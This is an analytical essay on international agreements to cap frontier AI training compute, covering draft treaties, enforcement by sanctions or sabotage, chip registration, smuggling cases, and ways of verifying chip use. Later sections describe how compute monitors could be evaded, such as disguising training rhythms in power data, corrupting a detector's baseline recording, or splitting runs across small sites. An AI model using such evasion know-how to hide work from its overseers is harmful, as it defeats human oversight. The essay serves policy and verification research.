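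When a limit applies to individual chips, companies can design chips to stay under it, as Nvidia did under American export rules. The 2022 rules limited the speed of links between chips, and Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. After the 2023 rules capped computing performance more tightly, it designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's computing capacity but more memory. Scher and colleagues largely avoid this problem by adding up the capacity of a whole cluster and also limiting its memory. It would take 107 H20s to exceed their limit on computing capacity, but only 14 to exceed their limit on memory.

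A developer could still build many clusters just under the limit. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million. If they could train together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft treats clusters as one if they work together or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, but inspectors would struggle to notice cooperation between sites they don't know about.

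Barnett suggests that a memory cap on unmonitored clusters might stop this. Standard training methods need around 16 bytes of memory for each weight, so 1,280 GB can hold a model of about 80 billion weights during training, and many leading models are several times larger. Developers can split a bigger model between sites, but they then have to send far more data between them. The cap restricts inference much less, because 1,280 GB is enough to run the largest open models.

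The draft risks covering too many processors inside weapons. Suppose an army keeps its drones in a depot, and each carries a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots with 64 GB of memory. If these computers count as AI chips, 21 of them exceed the memory limit, although together they have less than a tenth of the permitted computing capacity. They run models that are already trained, and nobody could train a frontier model on them. The annex could exempt processors installed in a vehicle or weapon while still counting spare modules in a warehouse. Basing the exemption on the hardware's form, rather than on who owns it, would keep the army's data centres under the treaty.

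Scientific supercomputers are a more serious problem because they could train large models. The draft lists "every supercomputer" as a covered cluster. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has nearly 45,000 AMD processors, each about as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. At 40% of top speed, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in 16 hours. It mainly simulates nuclear weapons, so the United States would be very reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near it.

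Japan's Fugaku supercomputer uses ordinary processors with no separate AI chips, yet its capacity at 16-bit precision equals that of about 2,200 H100s. A treaty that covered only AI accelerators would miss it. Measuring capacity regardless of chip type, as Scher and colleagues do, seems clearly better for machines of this size. Most scientific simulation needs 64-bit numbers, so a supercomputer's operators could accept restrictions on low-precision arithmetic and lose relatively little.

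### The council and the states outside it

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. The two could admit other members. Parties outside the Council could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

The two-member Council reflects where frontier AI development takes place, but a deadlock between its members would in effect loosen the limits, because improving algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both members approve it. A drafter could reverse this default by having the thresholds fall on a fixed schedule unless both members agree to stop.

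The treaty also needs conditions for raising its limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. Scher and colleagues give their treaty unlimited duration and suggest conditions such as a long record of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

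Treaty states can buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, provided they give notice and the technical body tracks the shipment. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of both Council members, even between treaty states. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a state could join the treaty, build a chip factory and then leave. States outside the treaty face a presumption of refusal for both chips and equipment, though they could still rent monitored chips in a treaty state through the cloud.

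The MIRI Technical Governance Team would also offer states incentives to join, such as access to shared clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. Members might ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out. The team's main worries about non-parties include researchers moving to those states and better algorithms that reduce the need for chips. To limit both, the draft would forbid members and their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere.

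These rules could work against most holdouts, because the United States, China and their close partners make nearly all the world's AI chips. They would not work if China stayed out, because it has its own supply. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because many governments do not recognise it as a state. There is a precedent for this, since Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

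A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. The requirement might restrain a small state, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its chips before leaving. Finke assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, and concludes that a great power would stay in the agreement mainly to protect its reputation.

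Finke would require only four months' notice to withdraw, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. A party that saw an outsider catching up could then leave in time to stay ahead. A short notice period makes signing less risky, but it gives the remaining members less time to respond.

### Other drafts

Several other proposals would be easier to sign or simpler to state. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets a ban at 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21. Its great advantage is that it explicitly covers "civilian or military" systems, so a government could not easily argue that its armed forces were exempt.

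But Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development, which would outlaw dozens of existing models. The lower threshold would also cover small university projects, since the 16-chip cluster reaches 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours. The text defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but doesn't include a way to convert the 8-bit and 16-bit operations that developers mostly use. States would report their own hardware and negotiate an inspection agency later, so at first the ban would depend largely on states reporting honestly.

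In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The states that make the newest chips would sell them only to countries that met safety rules set by an international agency. They would start with a registry, which would need reports from only six companies, and later add audits and security features on the chips. The agreement would need few participants. It would also cover few products, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Buyers cannot easily stockpile these chips, since each generation soon becomes outdated.

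Belfield recognises that such an agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries. Countries outside it might also resent it as they resent the NPT, which lets some states keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. In 2024 Belfield judged that China was years if not decades from self-sufficiency in chips, but Huawei's expansion since then makes that estimate less reassuring. The agreement also sets no fixed limit on training, so it would slow the leading developers only as much as their own regulators wanted.

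Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, and states would have to pause development if an institute found an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and it would need both the United States and China to join. Governments might accept it more readily than a ban because they would give up little until an institute found such a risk.

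Tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe, as Scholefield and colleagues stress. They also note that institutes may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. China would then have to trust an American institute to stop an American company, and vice versa. Testing during training reduces the risk of finding a problem too late, but the model may already be capable enough to cause harm by the time a test finds one.

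| Draft | What it limits | Main threshold | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training, clusters, chip sales and research | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; declaration above 16 H100-equivalents | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Miotti | Development, possession and use of models | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation above 10^21 | Negotiation; reports to the UN Security Council |
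| Belfield | Access to the newest chips | Compliance with agency rules | Loss of chip supply |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models that fail an audit | Left to the safety institutes | States must pause development |

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a different kind of agreement, in which one international project would have an effective monopoly on building human-level AI. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global satellite network. Scholefield and colleagues reject exemptions for an international laboratory, so supporters of strong limits disagree about whether anyone should train above the limit.

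For someone mainly worried about loss of control, the draft by Scher and colleagues is the strongest of these, because its limits apply before anyone has to prove that a model is dangerous. The conditional treaty is a more plausible first agreement, and it would be most useful if a later ban could reuse its registers and reporting rules.

### What follows a breach

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

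The consensus rule is a serious flaw because either Council member could block a short-notice inspection of its own territory and, as the text stands, apparently also a finding against itself. A drafter could bar the accused member from voting, as many organisations do, but Washington and Beijing would probably both refuse, which would leave the Council's powers applying mainly to other states.

Sanctions are the least dangerous penalty and the easiest to agree on, but they work slowly. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. A breach of an AI treaty could succeed in months, so sanctions would have to hurt quickly, which is hard with an economy the size of China's or America's. They are more promising against smaller states that depend on imported chips.

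The draft authorises "protective actions" in emergencies. A party with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage it by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the facility. It must normally try other measures first, state its reasons publicly and stop once the threat has gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The draft bases the right to take these actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though it stretches that right to cover pre-emptive attacks.

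The main objection is that the attacker judges its own evidence. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and a member that carried it out could presumably veto any criticism. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe when the target is a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues reply that states would consider such attacks anyway, and that rules written in advance make the threat clearer and misuse less likely. This is a reasonable reply, but perhaps few parliaments would ratify a treaty that formally permits bombing.

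Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rely on such threats without waiting for a treaty. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would start with espionage and covert sabotage of the rival's training runs. If these failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centres or power plants. The prospect of these attacks would deter both sides from making such a bid.

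They argue against a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit, and because states will break a treaty with no verification or threat of force behind it. They also think data centres are hard to defend, since building one underground takes three to five times as long. To keep an attack from turning into a wider war, they would have states agree in advance on what each level of response means and build data centres far from cities.

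Deterrence depends on each side understanding what the other has done. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when the software has no bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A victim may therefore not realise it has received a warning, or may blame a rival for its own software bug. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argued in April 2025 that MAIM needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

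Scher and colleagues also mention a less violent option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let either side permanently shut down the other's clusters. The switches would make breaking the treaty much less attractive, but they could also let a rival or a hacker disable a large part of a country's economy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology, finds that no form of hardware-based enforcement is yet reliable enough for governments to depend on.

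All these responses work better against a large known site than a small hidden one. The MIRI team warns that a state that doubts it can stop a rival's secret project may join the race instead. Sanctions and sabotage can deter a breach only if the other parties have a good chance of finding the chips.

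## Finding and registering the chips

Inspectors would find most of the world's AI chips by asking their owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. None of these companies could easily hide its data centres. The other 29% would be harder to find, as would any chips that a government wanted to keep secret.

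Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners report every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to their own government. Each government then has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to send the technical body a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Governments must update it at least every 90 days.

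On the first day, before the paperwork was complete, national and international staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips, and they would start monitoring every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The timetable allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100. This conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate everything. A state that had overlooked a small university cluster would be in breach on day 121. A drafter could fix this by making 120 days the deadline for owners to report and two years the deadline for inspectors to finish looking.

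Honest mistakes would be common in the first register. A cloud company and its tenant might both list the same servers, or each might assume the other had listed them. A clerk might enter an eight-chip server as one chip. Someone trying to cheat would more likely omit a whole site, or divide a large cluster into groups of 16 or fewer, which the draft forbids. An omission looks the same whether or not it was deliberate, so inspectors need a second set of records.

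### Checking declarations against sales

That second set comes from the sellers. National authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and international inspectors would check samples. The number of chips ever made, minus those certified as destroyed, should equal the number declared plus those in transit, in storage or in holdings too small to declare. Scher and colleagues set no separate deadline for this comparison, but their day-10 target depends on it. That target seems optimistic for chips that have changed hands several times.

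Inspectors can use small samples if they draw them from the factory's list. If 1% of the chips on that list are missing, an inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one missing chip. A sample drawn from the owners' declarations would never include the missing chips.

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors after its founding in 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Comparing the two numbers revealed a gap of 50,000 chips but not where they had gone. ABC15's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of a Chinese electronics executive for conspiring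 to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, though no court has yet tested the charge.

Some gaps would have innocent explanations. Nvidia sold nearly 900,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, in 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI. Together they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Owners have presumably scrapped or resold some without keeping proof, but the draft counts even a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Unless negotiators agreed on an allowance for old chips, most states would appear to be in violation from the start.

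### What a 1% error would hide

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running. A discrepancy of 1% of the total sold would leave about 200,000 H100-equivalents unlocated.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that this compute needs over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. That figure covers only the chips, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The missing 200,000 chips would therefore draw about 270 megawatts in a data centre, as much as 200,000 American homes. At 40% of top speed, they would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

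The stock has grown since then. If it grew 2.6x during 2026, in line with the growth rate given earlier, 1% of it is now about 520,000 H100-equivalents.

Keeping the number of missing chips below 29,000, enough for the 100-day run worked out at the start, would require accounts accurate to 0.15% of the 2025 stock. Public data are far less accurate: most of Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The companies' own records should be much better, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, unlike the plutonium solutions that nuclear inspectors have to measure. A register also has to include chips in warehouses and on loading docks, because the 4 million H100-equivalents that were sold but not yet running are twenty times the 1% error.

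### Small holdings and new chips

Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Scher and colleagues would move clusters below 1,000 into larger monitored buildings, where the owners could keep using them remotely. Governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. They might also buy broken chips so nobody repairs them for a secret cluster. National authorities would move the chips, international inspectors would accompany the major moves, and the technical body could require a chain-of-custody record for each load.

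Sealing servers is a reasonable stopgap until there is room for them in a monitored building. Staff switch the servers off, close them with numbered tamper-evident seals and come back to check the numbers. The method is familiar, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. But an intact seal doesn't show that the server behind it is real, so inspectors would have to run each machine before sealing it.

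New chips are easier to follow because inspectors can start at the factory. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reach a declared site. Any factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. If monitoring proved impossible in general, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips.

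The easiest way to steal chips is probably to record good ones as faulty. A silicon wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100, and some are always faulty. If a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, it makes about 600,000 processors, and managers who overstate the share of faulty ones by two percentage points can divert 12,000 good ones every month. Inspectors therefore have to count the scrap as well as the output. They can also check the number of processors against the amount of memory used. Each H100 uses five stacks of memory, so the managers would also have to hide the use of 60,000 stacks a month. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar cross-check, comparing estimated chip sales with the supply of memory, packaging and wafers.

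After that, every planned transfer, even within one country, needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors may observe it. For international transfers, both governments agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a state can move chips without prior notice or approval but must report the move as soon as practicable. An arrival that doesn't match the notice, or repeated emergency transfers, would be a reason to investigate.

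The volume of notices would be large but manageable. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If each notice covered 1,000 chips, that would mean about nine notices a day from one supplier. Two weeks' notice should cause buyers little delay, since Epoch AI assumes chips take about three months to go from sale to operation.

### Searching for undeclared sites

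The last step is to look for undeclared clusters. States would use national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence) and report their suspicions to the technical body, which could send inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect this to get harder as sites get smaller. The power figures below use the average calculated above, about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How hard to find, per Scher and colleagues | Target for registration |
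|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Probably findable | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Uncertain | Day 10 |
| 100 | 130 kW | Difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 20 kW | Difficult | Year 2 |

A large data centre needs a substation, transmission lines and rows of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph, and thermal sensors can detect its heat. Analysts can estimate its power use from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from the power use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this method, along with company disclosures, to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a Chinese site should be easier to spot than an American one with the same computing capacity.

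Newer public data support the top row of the table. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that by September 2026 its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Epoch AI later counted 99 sites with a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each. At the rate used in the table, 200 megawatts is enough for about 150,000 H100-equivalents. A small research group using commercial imagery can measure sites of that size, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better.

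The database is weaker evidence about hidden sites. Epoch AI finds the data centres it lists largely through company announcements, news reports and social media, and then studies satellite images and building permits. Most of the owners were publicising their sites. Measuring a known building is much easier than finding it among all the others in a country. The database also provides little evidence about sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which are far smaller than its average site.

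Better chips make the search harder. One cabinet of 72 Nvidia B200s has about as much computing power as 160 H100s, so 10,000 H100-equivalents now fit in roughly 60 cabinets. If a treaty fixes its detection targets in H100-equivalents, the chips that meet a given target will need less space and electricity each year. The largest sites, however, have grown. Epoch AI found that Colossus 1, in Tennessee, set the record at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and that the record has since doubled every seven months.

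A state could hide a data centre's power use by building it next to something that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants for this reason. They doubt that any large data centre now runs on buried transmission lines, because burying them takes a long time and satellites would see the digging. But a 1.3-megawatt site uses no more power than a hospital might. Below that size, inspectors would have to rely on purchase records and on informants such as cooling technicians, former employees and smugglers. Chips on a guarded military base with its own power supply would be even harder to find.

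### What smugglers have shown

The American export controls are already a practical test of tracking, and the results are poor. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, three times the discrepancy in the worked example.

The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to be reassuring, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for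 a range of 10% to 80%. Nearly nine-tenths of the documented total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro.

In the Supermicro case, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls and to three other charges (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Prosecutors say that Sun and two others conspired from around October 2023 to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and an accomplice loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). A co-founder of Supermicro, charged alongside Sun, has pleaded not guilty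 and is due to stand trial in March 2027.

An inspector who only counted stickers would have concluded that every server was present. A register should therefore identify each chip by a secret key inside it. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and only the genuine chip can return it with the right digital signature. Enforcement can also be slow. In this case, prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, more than two years after the alleged scheme began, although officials had put some shipments on hold well before that.

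Smuggling is in some ways an unfair test of a treaty, because China never agreed to the export controls and Chinese dealers break no Chinese law by selling the chips. Under a treaty, Chinese police would have to look for illegal chips. This would probably work against private dealers, but a government running a secret project could tell its police not to investigate it.

Chinese owners of smuggled chips may also be reluctant to declare them for the first register, because American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers. Owners would be more likely to declare the chips if the treaty offered an amnesty and barred governments from using the register to enforce export controls. The US government would dislike forgiving the smugglers, but otherwise the register would omit perhaps a third of China's computing capacity.

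### Chips that report their own location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced AI chips. Sellers could do this through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing.

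Timing signals can limit where a chip could be, because nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. A chip in Inner Mongolia is more than 4,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so it would need at least 40 milliseconds to answer a server there and could not pass for one in a Malaysian data centre.

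The bill was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The House had put it into the annual defence bill with two other export-control measures, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the package within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism from both parties of Nvidia's compliance with export law had helped the bill advance. Inspections or attestations could satisfy the version described in November, so the law might not put a location signal in any chip.

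For a treaty, such signals would be useful but limited. They can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not whether it is in the declared building or a hidden one across the road. Existing chips would need a firmware update, which a state could refuse to install. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a government's attack, and someone who extracted a chip's key could answer for it from anywhere. China may also object to American chips that report their location. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20.

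### Counting China's own chips

Outsiders know much less about Huawei's output than about Nvidia's. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's range is about 676,000 to 930,000 chips for Nvidia's H100 and H200, and 6,250 to 25,000 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The top of the Huawei range is four times the bottom, and Epoch AI warns against taking it too literally. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because information is scarce.

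Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how many chips China has. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. With smuggled chips included, the estimated total is between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If Beijing declared 1.5 million, nobody relying on public data could tell whether it was being honest or leaving out a million. American intelligence agencies may have a better estimate, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only a hope that they do.

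Supporters of a treaty reply that inspectors would have access to the factories. China's supply chain is also narrow, and its weakest part is memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Inspectors who counted the memory stacks leaving Chinese factories could calculate a fairly tight upper bound on the number of new chips.

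This works well for future production, but it does little for chips made before the inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies make their own estimates of these chips before the treaty takes effect. They also argue that even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through channels that left a record. That is more plausible for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, because Beijing controls Huawei's records. A drafter could ask for records of Huawei's past production and memory purchases as a condition of signing, and offer Nvidia's in exchange.

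### Training across many small sites

Registers work best if large training runs need large sites, which is becoming less true. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates over fast links. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. The next year the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights over internet connections, on eight-chip machines spread across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which the draft requires approval.

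The draft's rule on cooperating clusters formally covers this case, and its research ban extends to decentralised training. But the basic method is already public, and a legal definition does not help inspectors find the machines.

How much this matters depends on the size of the run. If spreading chips across sites didn't slow them down, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1,800 sites with 16 H100s each. Somebody would have to buy 29,000 chips, rent the rooms and keep the staff quiet, and sales records or a whistleblower would probably expose the project. A run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need only 18 such sites. Its 290 chips are less than 0.002% of the world's stock, too few for any audit to notice they were missing.

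## Checking what registered chips are used for

A register can show that a data centre holds 100,000 H100s, but those chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. Inspectors have to find out which, ideally without learning the owner's secrets. The machines hold training data, unpublished algorithms, clients' documents and model weights, and the weights of a leading model fit on a portable drive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure.

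Inspectors of a known data centre have to establish that the declared work is what the owner says it is and obeys the rules, and that the chips have done no other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called compute accounting. The owner keeps a log of what each chip did, inspectors test whether the log is true, and the two sides then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a violation.

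Accounts of chip use have to be very accurate to reveal a run that exceeds a treaty's limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% of top speed. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so a run of that size would use 0.08% of them.

### Re-running samples of declared work

The owner first divides the log into segments, for example ten minutes of work on one eight-chip server. Each segment records the program, its inputs and its results. As the work happens, the owner sends the inspectors a hash of each segment, a short string of digits computed from its data. The hash reveals practically nothing about the segment. Any later change to the segment would produce a different hash, so the owner cannot secretly rewrite the log.

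Later, the inspectors choose segments at random. The owner sends the full records of those segments to a separate cluster that both sides have checked, and the cluster reruns the work. Inspectors learn only whether the results match.

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling serial numbers from a factory's list. If 1% of the segments are false, re-running 300 random ones finds at least one false segment with probability 1 - 0.99^300, or about 95%, however long the log is. But 1% of a year's computing at the site above is enough for a dozen runs at the treaty's limit. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, which is roughly enough for one such run, finding one with 96% confidence takes 3,200 segments, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. One eight-chip server could re-run that many ten-minute segments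 in about three weeks. Segments of a large training run would need a bigger cluster, because each step of the run uses thousands of chips at once.

The calculation assumes that the owner cannot predict which segments the inspectors will choose, that the segments are about equally long, and that a re-run always exposes a false record. If a re-run exposed a false record only half the time, the chance of finding one in 300 re-runs would fall from 95% to 78%. The calculation also assumes that hidden work leaves a false record that a re-run can test. The cluster cannot re-run a segment logged as idle. An owner could also declare that a job took ten minutes when it took six, and the results would still match.

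Even when an owner reports its work honestly, rerunning that work may not give exactly the same result, because chips round off their sums and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is already reproducible to the last bit when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that achieves this for a leading model with supposedly little loss of speed. Owners would have to log all these settings, and many do not yet run their services this way.

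The separate cluster is the harder requirement. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the owner's business if it is secure, but could obtain everything sent to it if it is not. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a way to address part of the problem. Each computation is repeated on several clusters with different hardware, so that one compromised cluster cannot fake a match. This protects the inspectors, but it also means the owner's data could leak from several places.

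### Measuring power and heat

Sensors can help find work that is missing from the log. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls with the cycle, whereas serving customers produces a more irregular pattern. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so thermal sensors measure much the same thing, but respond more slowly.

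Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two meter readings a second. A 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at each site, so inspectors would have to combine readings over longer periods.

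They also tried eight ways to disguise training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms on 0.1% of days without training. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

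A probe on a single chip picks up far more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including on models new to it. The hardest disguise to detect was training a small set of added weights in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The software caught this 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra test for the brief dip in power when the weights change raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

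*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so inspectors did not have to anticipate every disguise. The software found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip produced false alarms at that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

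The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the software missed all of the best-hidden training yet appeared to work normally. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the owner make the recording, and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. The experiment used one chip and one small model, while a cloud company would have to record every kind of work its customers run.

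Power readings are much worse at showing how much work the chips did. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner can run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for other work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this effect on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* Inspectors with only a power meter and a check of the declared number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of normal capacity.

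Re-running the declared work and making several assumptions about the hidden work lowered the upper bound on the share of capacity it could use to 5.9%. This also requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, which they cannot yet determine with any deployable method. Even 5.9% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s could exceed 10^24 operations in two days. Sensors are therefore more useful for recognising training than for measuring total computation.

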